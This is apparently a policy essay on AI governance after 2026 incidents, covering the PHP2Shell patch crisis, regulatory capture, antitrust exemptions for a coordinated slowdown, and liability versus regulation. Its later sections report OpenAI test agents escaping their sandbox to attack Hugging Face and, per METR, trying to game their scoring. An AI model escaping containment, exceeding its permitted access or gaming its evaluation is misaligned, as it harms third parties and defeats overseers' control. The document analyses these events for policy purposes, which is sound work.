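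The secret came out about two days before the release. One leak came from a forum user who didn't know about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. The foundation also accuses the company Chainguard of shipping the repair to its customers early, which gave attackers a chance to study it. The foundation brought its announcement forward by a day and released the repair on 21 October. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

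Security companies saw the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, days before the patches, and "mass activity" soon after the patches, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). But many of these attempts seem to have failed. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass break-ins, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The security journalist Zack Whittaker admitted that the wave of hacking he had expected hadn't come.

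Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, attributes the lack of a disaster to the secret distribution of patches but also to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. It is impossible to say how much each contributed. Irei asks whether the whole response was an overreaction. The outcome can't settle that, because it would have been the same whether the response was successful or unnecessary.

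The repair was also incomplete. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them, about 15%, used versions too old to receive the patch. The security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get it. On 19 November PHP fixed another seven critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026). Four days later his *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) described another flaw that reopened the same attack route.

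Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automated tools for finding flaws tend to favour defenders. The PHP case supports this up to a point, since researchers using AI found a working attack and reported it before criminals used it widely. But repairing the flaws took longer than finding them, another ten weeks. The repair may never be installed on every server, and an attacker needs only one that its owner forgot.

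### Who pays for the defences

A week before the crisis, Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, described PHP's security team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time and resources. Barron (2026), in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, wrote that people using AI tools had added to the team's workload with an influx of reports. Many of these didn't describe security flaws, but someone still had to read and sort them.

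This is the free-rider problem again. Suppose an extra security engineer costs $200,000 a year and saves each of 1,000 companies $1,000 a year in expected losses. Together they would gain $1 million, five times the cost, but no single company would pay $200,000 to save $1,000, and each would rather wait for the others to pay. The foundation is now asking businesses that depend on PHP for money. A government could pay for the engineer without passing a law about AI.

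### The November outages

Installing repairs in a hurry has its own risks. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

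The exception is the NSA's outage, which the director of national intelligence attributed to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. One case is weak evidence of a general problem, but there was an earlier and much larger outage in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. Jackson uses that incident to show how one firm's error can spread through its customers.

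A hospital that receives an urgent patch must decide whether to test it first. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of shutting down the hospital's computers for a day, and three days of testing would remove that risk. If each day of waiting brings a 0.5% chance of an attack that shuts the computers down for ten days, testing adds an expected 0.15 days of downtime and prevents only 0.02, so the hospital should install the patch at once. If the daily chance of attack is 0.05%, testing adds only 0.015 days and is slightly better. AI makes the first case more likely, because attackers can use it to work out an attack from a published patch more quickly. It may therefore be worth installing more patches untested and accepting more of the outages they cause, especially in a hospital that can work on paper for a day.

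### Speed and scope

Resilience is the fastest of these approaches if the preparation is already in place. A backup generator starts within seconds of a blackout, and nobody has to establish first whether a criminal, a foreign government or an AI agent's mistake caused it. Building the capacity takes much longer. One flaw was not urgent for the PHP team for about two years, and repairing it took another ten weeks once it became urgent.

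General preparation can limit harm from developers that no statute or pledge reaches, including foreign companies and anonymous people who modify open models. It is also useful in emergencies that don't involve AI, so the money is less likely to be wasted. But it puts much of the cost on potential victims. A hospital that buys backup systems because AI has made hacking easier can't charge the developers for them, and unless liability or some other rule makes developers pay, they have no more reason to be careful than before. People who can't afford defences, or don't know they need them, remain exposed, such as the owners of unpatched servers.

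## Regulatory capture, and which routes resist it

AI companies hire lobbyists, which the owners of unpatched servers rarely do. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying the US government in 2024, nearly seven times as much as in 2023. This lobbying may lead to better-informed laws or to laws that suit OpenAI.

### Capture, lobbying and expertise

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or rule-maker is steered towards the interests of the industry it is meant to restrain. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss add that the industry must cause this deliberately, and that regulation must repeatedly depart from the public interest. Without those conditions, almost any law a company had influenced would count as captured.

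Suppose a regulator plans to test whether models can help someone make a biological weapon, and a developer says the test gives false alarms. If the developer publishes data that others can check, the regulator is relying on honest expertise, even though the developer benefits. If the developer only argues for an easier test at a public hearing, it is lobbying, and the regulator can refuse. The regulator is captured if it keeps dropping tests that would have protected the public, perhaps because nobody on its staff can judge the developer's claims. Someone who saw only the final rule could not tell which had happened.

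### How industries get their way

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves it. Part of his evidence was that American states set stricter weight limits for trucks where trucks were a greater threat to railways. Mancur Olson had already explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups with little at stake.

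Suppose weakening a rule would save five companies $400 million each and cost 300 million people $10 each. The companies would gain $2 billion and the public would lose $3 billion, so the change would be a net loss. But each company could spend $50 million on lobbying and still gain $350 million if it succeeded, while a citizen would probably value the hour it takes to write to her senator at more than the $10 she would lose.

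Companies also control information, since a regulator that wants to know how a model behaves usually has to ask its developer. Dickinson points out that companies often present their own practices as the standard everyone should meet. They can also influence which problems officials discuss (political scientists call this agenda-setting).

People who move between government and industry bring both knowledge and contacts. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The senator's departure didn't change what the lobbyists knew about policy, so clients had apparently been paying for access.

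### Evidence about AI policy

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influenced American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, and 13 mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the industry's control of information. Seven mentioned influence over the media, and seven thought officials deferred to AI companies because of their status.

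The study gives a useful list of things to look for. It doesn't show how often any of them works, because it records the opinions of a small group and doesn't compare any rules with what the public would have wanted.

Later figures mostly measure effort to influence policy. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 458 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024. Leading the Future, a political group backed by investors and an OpenAI co-founder, raised $125 million in 2025 and wants one national policy instead of separate state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI rules. Parts of the industry are therefore funding opposing sides, which the simplest version of Stigler's theory leaves out.

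The AI industry has also lost in Congress. Much of the industry wanted a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the House of Representatives passed one in 2025, but the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

### Whether AI rules favour the biggest companies

Dickinson argues that AI-specific rules will favour incumbents because incumbents help to write them. His main example is California's 2018 privacy law. A property developer had funded a ballot initiative that would have let voters pass strong privacy protections directly. Legislators rushed out their own bill to stop the initiative, relying partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders. Dickinson says the law contained vague definitions that large platforms could exploit, and imposed costs that they could bear more easily than small advertising firms could. He accepts that the law still expanded people's rights.

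Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. If a rule costs every company $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion and 25% for a start-up with $20 million. But legislators can exempt small companies. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for which $5 million would be less than 1%.

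Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks makes a similar charge against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accusing him of using fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that generic drug makers can't afford it.

Wei's experts mostly feared instead that capture would lead to weak rules or none. SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, fits their fear better. OpenAI opposed it, and the AI Now Institute, which is very critical of the industry, notes that even Anthropic first opposed the bill and then offered only hedged support. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so few start-ups had reason to worry. SB 53, which passed a year later, dropped SB 1047's compulsory outside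 audits.

Both Sacks and Wei's experts could be right, but about different companies. A developer that already runs expensive safety tests may gain from a rule that makes everyone run them, while one that doesn't will want the requirement removed. Dickinson warns that lawmakers may mistake a company's strategy for neutral expertise, though he does not conclude that they should shun advice from industry. Lawmakers could make that mistake even without any AI-specific rule.

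### How companies could bend each alternative

| Approach | How the industry could bend it | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|
| AI-specific rules | Help to draft them, or keep the regulator short of money | Public drafts and rival lobbyists |
| General law and liability | Settle awkward cases, or persuade a legislature to grant immunity | Many separate courts and prosecutors |
| Self-regulation | Write the standards and choose the auditors | Antitrust law and published audits |
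| Professional norms | Fund friendly researchers and dismiss critics | Independent funding and whistleblower laws |
| Built-in safeguards | Choose them in the first place | Outside testing |
| Narrow AI | Define "narrow" to fit existing products | Tests of what a system can do |
| Forecasts and expert panels | Pay for favourable ones | Publishing every question and answer |
| General resilience | Steer spending towards their own products | Open competition for contracts |

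Self-regulation is the easiest route to capture, because the industry writes the rules itself. The US National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 its members were due to vote on allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. General law provided a remedy. A maker of plastic pipes sued under antitrust law and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988 in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head*.

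Built-in safeguards hardly need capturing, since a private company designs them and can remove them.

Courts resist capture better than regulators do. A company cannot privately discuss a pending case with a federal judge, and winning over one judge does not bind the others. But most American states elect at least some judges, and companies can use those elections to gain influence. For example, a coal executive spent $3 million helping to elect a judge to West Virginia's highest court, and the judge then voted to overturn a $50 million verdict against the executive's company. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the judge should have stood aside.

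Companies can also influence precedent, without influencing judges, by choosing which cases to settle. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the law professor Marc Galanter observed that an organisation with many lawsuits can settle the ones it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win, so that published decisions come to favour it over time. OpenAI fought Mark Walters's defamation claim and won a helpful ruling, while Character.AI and Google settled with Megan Garcia before trial. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, and settling also gave Garcia's family money sooner.

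A legislature can undo all of this protection at once, so people who prefer courts because they distrust legislatures still depend on legislatures not to restrict the courts. After American cities began to sue gun makers over shootings, Congress passed a law in 2005 that blocked most such suits, including some already in court. The LawAI (2025) comments on California's frontier AI policy call safe harbours that limit liability "a risky bet" while the risks are so uncertain.

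Forecasts and expert panels are vulnerable to capture because someone has to pay for them. In the 1960s an American sugar industry group paid Harvard scientists for a review that played down sugar's role in heart disease, and the published article did not mention the money. A company might get a similar result from honest experts by commissioning several panels and publishing only a favorable report. If each panel has a 20% chance of concluding that an unsafe model is safe, a developer that commissions ten independent panels has an 89% chance of getting at least one such report.

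Resilience spending is also open to capture, though less obviously. AI developers sell some of the best tools for finding software flaws, so a government that buys them pays the companies whose models helped make hacking easier. The purchase may still be sensible, but those companies have good reason to recommend it over alternatives such as hiring more staff to install patches.

### The companies' case for an antitrust exemption

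In the autumn of 2026, frontier developers asked for an exemption from one part of general law, antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition.

Senators had already secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. A June essay in Lawfare quoted Anthropic as saying it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, and warned that antitrust law might hinder such a pause.

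Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) made the fullest case in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared a repeat of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He thought a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

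His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of its competitors.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

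Amodei thinks slowing down could give safety research an extra year or two, and he wants developers to slow down together so that none gives up a commercial advantage. He acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He also mentions that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for advocating AI rules.

### The backlash

Law360 reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's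 Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

A leading AI developer gains from a slowdown even if its concern about the danger is sincere. Suppose one developer is three months ahead and everyone agrees to work at half speed. The others then need six months to reach where the leader is now, so its lead has doubled. It also has longer to sell each model before a better one arrives. The danger may still be real, but the leader's support for a slowdown is weak evidence that one is needed.

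The law professor Zephyr Teachout made the broadest objection in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argued that AI companies were seeking immunity from antitrust law, a new regulator of their own, and federal preemption, which would override state laws. In her view, new regulators are far easier to control than old laws, and immunity could be worth trillions of dollars. She attributed these demands to habit as well as greed, since Section 230, a federal law, has shielded internet companies from many lawsuits for thirty years.

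Teachout also thinks collusion would weaken liability. One way it could do so is by making negligence harder to prove. If one developer installs a safeguard and another doesn't, a victim can point to the first as proof that the second could have done better. If all developers agree to leave the safeguard out, the victim loses that comparison.

She is less convincing when she says investors won't fund a product whose maker admits it could destroy civilisation. Amodei was warning of catastrophe while Anthropic prepared its share sale, and investors had already put billions of dollars into companies that gave similar warnings.

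Her description also fits Anthropic less well than some of its competitors. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, called for federal legislation covering risk assessment, audits and the pace of development. According to the passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. His position on preemption and liability is therefore close to Teachout's. OpenAI, by contrast, asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI laws. In the same letter, as Dickinson notes, it recommended banning models from its Chinese competitor DeepSeek.

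### What existing antitrust law allows

Courts condemn some agreements, such as fixing prices, almost automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by whether they do more harm than good to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about a professional society that forbade engineers to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition.

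Safety cooperation has also served as cover for collusion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint anti-smog programme to delay pollution controls by agreeing not to compete in developing them. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

Sharing safety research looks much safer legally than agreeing to slow down. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the unnamed antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but would welcome official guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department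 says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert preferred direct regulation of AI.

Uncertainty about antitrust law can still do harm. According to Just Security, company lawyers find the law too unclear to let researchers contact their counterparts at competitors about security. A March essay in Lawfare proposed that the antitrust agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, which they could do without legislation.

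*Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, asks the agencies to presume that companies may share information if it is old enough, suitably aggregated and not strategic. That presumption would protect a yearly survey of incidents, but it would do little for a developer that wanted to warn a competitor about a jailbreak it had just discovered.

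A coordinated slowdown is much harder to fit into existing law. Even the Mercatus Center, which favours free markets and often defends cooperation between competitors, would object to agreements that restrict output or suppress innovation, and a slowdown would deliberately do both. The companies could instead ask Congress to limit how fast AI is developed, since antitrust law lets competitors lobby together for legislation. Officials would then choose the limit and answer for it in public.

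That seems better than letting the companies choose it in private, although Congress might take years to act. If the danger is as close as Amodei believes, a temporary exemption with government supervision might be worth its risks. A broad exemption would remove the law used against the makers of steel pipes, just as AI developers are planning their own standards body.

### What makes capture harder

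Teachout wants many separate enforcers, including state attorneys general and private citizens who can sue. Suppose an industry has a 40% chance of capturing any one enforcer. If there are five, and each capture is independent of the others, the industry has about a 1% chance of capturing them all. Preemption would leave a single federal enforcer and return that chance to 40%.

More enforcers also create more chances for abuse. If each of 50 state attorneys general had an independent 5% chance of suing an AI company for political reasons, there would be a 92% chance of at least one such suit. A court could throw the case out, but the company would still have to pay its lawyers.

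Public evidence helps because outsiders can check it without permission. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because federal law made chemical factories report their toxic releases. If companies had instead reported their releases to a committee of their own boards, as the September accord provides for AI audits, the programme might still have a good reputation.

A regulator also needs its own experts and enough money. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework under which a centre in the Commerce Department would test frontier models before release. The centre could not block a model, and a developer could release its model if the testers missed their deadline. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the institute thinks government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private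 assessors. But a developer that disliked the tests could lobby for a smaller testing budget without having to change the framework, and few voters would notice.

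## Whether the alternatives can replace AI-specific rules

Doing without AI-specific rules may seem appealing if companies can weaken them simply by keeping the regulator short of money. Whether that would work depends on how much the alternatives can achieve on their own.

### Substitutes and complements

An alternative is a substitute for an AI-specific rule if it makes the rule unnecessary, and a complement if it works better alongside the rule. For example, if every bank refused to buy AI agents that could send payments without a person's approval, that refusal would be a substitute for a statute requiring banks to get that approval, because the statute would add almost nothing.

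Liability and AI-specific rules can be complements, because a rule can make liability strong enough to deter accidents. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million to prevent an accident that would cost strangers $10 million. If the victims had only a 10% chance of tracing the accident to the developer and winning damages, the developer would expect to pay $1 million and would save money by letting the accident happen. If a law required developers to report such accidents, and this raised the victims' chance to 60%, the developer would expect to pay $6 million, and preventing the accident would be cheaper.

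Legal economists have long asked when to use regulation, liability or both, and Sarel's *Restraining ChatGPT* asks the same about generative AI. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives the classic answer. Liability tends to work better when companies understand their risks better than officials do. It is also cheaper to run, because courts deal only with cases where someone claims to have been harmed. Regulation tends to work better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims would often fail to sue. All four considerations apply to frontier AI, and Shavell thought that many risks call for both liability and regulation.

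The alternatives can replace AI-specific rules only if together they reach every serious harm, they act soon enough, and the people using them can get the information they need. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 can't settle whether these conditions hold, but it is a useful test because people had to respond to it almost entirely with the alternatives.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks, and had put the agents in a test environment that was meant to have no route to the open internet. The agents got out, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, over roughly two and a half days.

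Hugging Face bore most of the known harm. It had to stop the attack, investigate it and repair its systems. The agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications, according to a company statement quoted in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. There were no reports of injuries, but a similar attack on a hospital could have been much worse.

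OpenAI did not know at first that its agents had done this. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly a day later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

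The main responses over the next four months were:

| Date in 2026 | Response | Route | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 16 July | Hugging Face stops the attack | Resilience | Nothing |
| Early August | 15 state attorneys general tell OpenAI to keep its records | General law | Nothing by itself, though destroying records would now be riskier |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena | General law | Evidence |
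| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish reports | Self-regulation | Nothing |
| 29 September | Six developers sign the White House accord | Self-regulation | Nothing |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena | General law | Evidence |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | General law | Changes and payments, if the state wins |

### How soon anyone acted

Resilience worked best, since Hugging Face's own defences ended the attack before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, so the company's built-in safeguards and internal rules did not contain the agents.

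After learning of the breach, OpenAI said in August that it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also tightened the isolation of its tests and added monitoring. These were real changes, made without a court order, but because they were voluntary, OpenAI could reverse them.

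State attorneys general also moved quickly, writing to OpenAI about two weeks after the company took responsibility, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) blamed a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" when he announced his subpoena. But California did not sue until about four months after the attack. At METR's latest doubling rate, models' time horizons would have more than doubled in that time. A lawsuit also changes nothing by itself until a judge rules or the company settles.

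This may be soon enough for a break-in that the victim can repair. It would be far too late if the agents had done something irreversible, and the law played no part in their choice of a target with good defences.

### Which laws applied

In *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need*, Bolt (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient. His view deserves some weight because his company was the victim of the attack. But the company also distributes other people's AI models, so new AI rules might be costly for it.

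The most obvious law to apply to the agents' attack on Hugging Face is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the attack, it would probably have been a crime under the Act. But the Act covers people who break into computers intentionally, and nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face, so prosecutors would find it hard to apply the Act to this case.

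Hugging Face could sue for negligence without proving intent, though it might not recover purely financial losses. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that rules on product releases would have missed the attack because it happened during testing.

California's AI-specific law didn't cover it either. KQED reports that SB 53's 15-day reporting duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, so OpenAI didn't have to tell the state anything. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that it was still strong but that legislators had more to do.

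SB 53's failure to cover the break-in supports Dickinson's complaint that legislators can't foresee what a technology will do. It is weaker evidence that they shouldn't have tried to regulate it, because the bill passed only after Wiener softened it in response to industry pressure, and a lower threshold might have covered the break-in.

### California's suit

The California Attorney General eventually sued OpenAI under general law. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that apply whether or not a company uses AI.

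California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI promised the public robust monitoring and secure test environments, then broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. Because OpenAI's promises are important to the case, self-regulation and general law complement each other here, though a developer that had promised less would be harder to sue.

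The second claim is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares, typically by something like a factory that fouls a town's air. California argues that anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer is at risk, and that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. If a court agrees, its ruling could correct one of the main weaknesses of resilience, which is that potential victims pay for the defences.

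OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. The objection about being singled out is a fair criticism of relying on lawsuits, because an order against OpenAI wouldn't bind Anthropic or Google, though both would notice it.

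California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If a court counted one violation for each of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI has admitted, the penalties would total about $400,000, roughly the value of METR's free computing credits for investigating the break-in. If it instead counted one violation for each misled customer, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. It is also asking for a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, which might matter more than the money.

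Public nuisance lawsuits have worked in California before, but slowly. In 2000 Santa Clara County sued companies that had sold lead paint, and other cities and counties joined the case. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A judge can order temporary changes much sooner, but the plaintiff would have to persuade the judge before a trial had tested the evidence.

### What outsiders could learn

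The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reports on an investigation that OpenAI could have refused. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data when they said their evidence was incomplete. They saw about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

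Hugging Face had thought the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. With this access, METR found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked, so they could make it accept answers they had obtained by cheating. A developer trying to prevent another attack would want to know this, and an outsider could hardly have worked it out from Hugging Face's records alone.

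But OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine and excluded earlier incidents in training, the later attack on its own infrastructure, and its plans to fix the problem. It could also remove almost any non-public information from the report, though METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report noted.

METR also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. It deserves credit for disclosing this concern, but an investigator who needs a company's permission to investigate again has a reason to soften its criticism.

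The states could demand evidence, but California says it received little. According to its complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages about selected incidents. A court can order a company to hand over more, though that takes time. OpenAI did tell investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

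California's allegations haven't been through a trial, and the 80 incidents may include many trivial ones. But the order of events suggests a weakness in relying on the alternatives. The states knew to send subpoenas because Hugging Face had caught the intruder. If the agents had attacked a company with weaker security, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out, and would have had no clear duty under SB 53 to report the attack.

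The case for replacing AI-specific rules is therefore weakest on information. General law provided a legal claim and the power to demand evidence, but only if a victim noticed the harm. The voluntary investigation produced much more detail, but it covered only the period OpenAI had agreed to let investigators examine.

### Liability or regulation

In November 2026, scholars at Harvard Law School's Rappaport Forum discussed what the break-in showed about how government should respond (Harvard Law Today, *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?*, 2026). Investors, senators and columnists had been arguing since the summer about whether liability would be enough.

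Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that, while Congress is doing little, liability lets victims sue without waiting for an AI statute. The Institute for Law & AI calls liability the most suitable tool for many of AI's harms.

In *The Real AI Fear*, a Wall Street Journal column, Kessler (2026) goes further and argues that liability pushes companies to be safe much more effectively than regulation does. His example is BMW and Mercedes, which received approval in Germany in 2024 for cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road. Both paused the feature in 2026 and went back to systems that require drivers to stay alert. The companies blamed costs, but Kessler thinks the real reason was that they would probably be liable for a crash while the car was driving itself.

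He may be right about the motive, though his evidence is weak. But the German carmakers also needed official approval before they could sell the feature, so the example can't show that liability alone would have been enough.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus made this kind of objection ten days earlier in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026). He agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but objects to using this as an argument against regulation, as he says the investor Joe Lonsdale did in an interview that David Sacks shared. Marcus argues that aviation has both liability and regulation, and that commercial flying wouldn't be safe without several layers of regulation. He also quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who lists what government provides for cars, planes, drugs and finance: standards, checks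 that companies meet them, incident reporting and investigation, and liability.

Marcus argued about this with Senator Josh Hawley at a hearing in May 2023. Hawley said that industries usually capture the agencies meant to control them, and asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue. Marcus answered that litigation could take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps, for example over mass-produced misinformation. When Hawley asked whether lawsuits would really be slower than Congress, Marcus said, "In some ways." According to Marcus, Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

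Hawley's question was a good one. Three years later Congress still had no general law on frontier AI, while families and states had taken developers to court. Marcus is right that supporting liability is no reason to oppose regulation, but legislators would still need to know which regulations would work. Aviation regulators, like nuclear inspectors, can draw on long engineering experience that frontier AI lacks. The comparison with aviation is more convincing for incident reporting and investigation, which are possible without knowing in advance what a safe model looks like.

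Marcus also complains that the Trump administration has done nothing about OpenAI's security incidents, whereas in June the Commerce Department took only hours to force two of Anthropic's models off the market over a possible danger. If he is right, how quickly officials apply general law depends heavily on which company they want to confront. He later called self-regulation and the White House's safety framework insufficient (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

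### A few duties to disclose

A middle position is to impose a few AI-specific duties on developers, mainly to make the other approaches work. Developers would have to report serious incidents, disclose how they test for danger, and leave employees free to raise concerns, but the government wouldn't decide which models they could build. Ramakrishnan would go further and give outside experts the power to check that developers investigate their risks.

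Incident reports would help with nearly every alternative. Victims could find out whom to sue, and insurers could start building the loss records they lack. Forecasters could estimate how often agents escape from tests, and hospitals could learn which defences had failed elsewhere. Researchers could check whether a company was keeping its promises. All of these approaches currently depend on what developers choose to publish.

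METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This could begin voluntarily. A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the online forum LessWrong thought OpenAI's terms had been too restrictive, and suggested that the law should compel companies to accept investigations of incidents above a set severity unless they offered the kind of access that US air-crash investigators get.

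Those investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence but can't fine anyone or write safety rules. Federal law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although victims can use the underlying facts. With a similar arrangement for AI, a company that investigates a danger could create less evidence against itself. This would also make some lawsuits harder, so there is a trade-off between learning from accidents and compensating victims.

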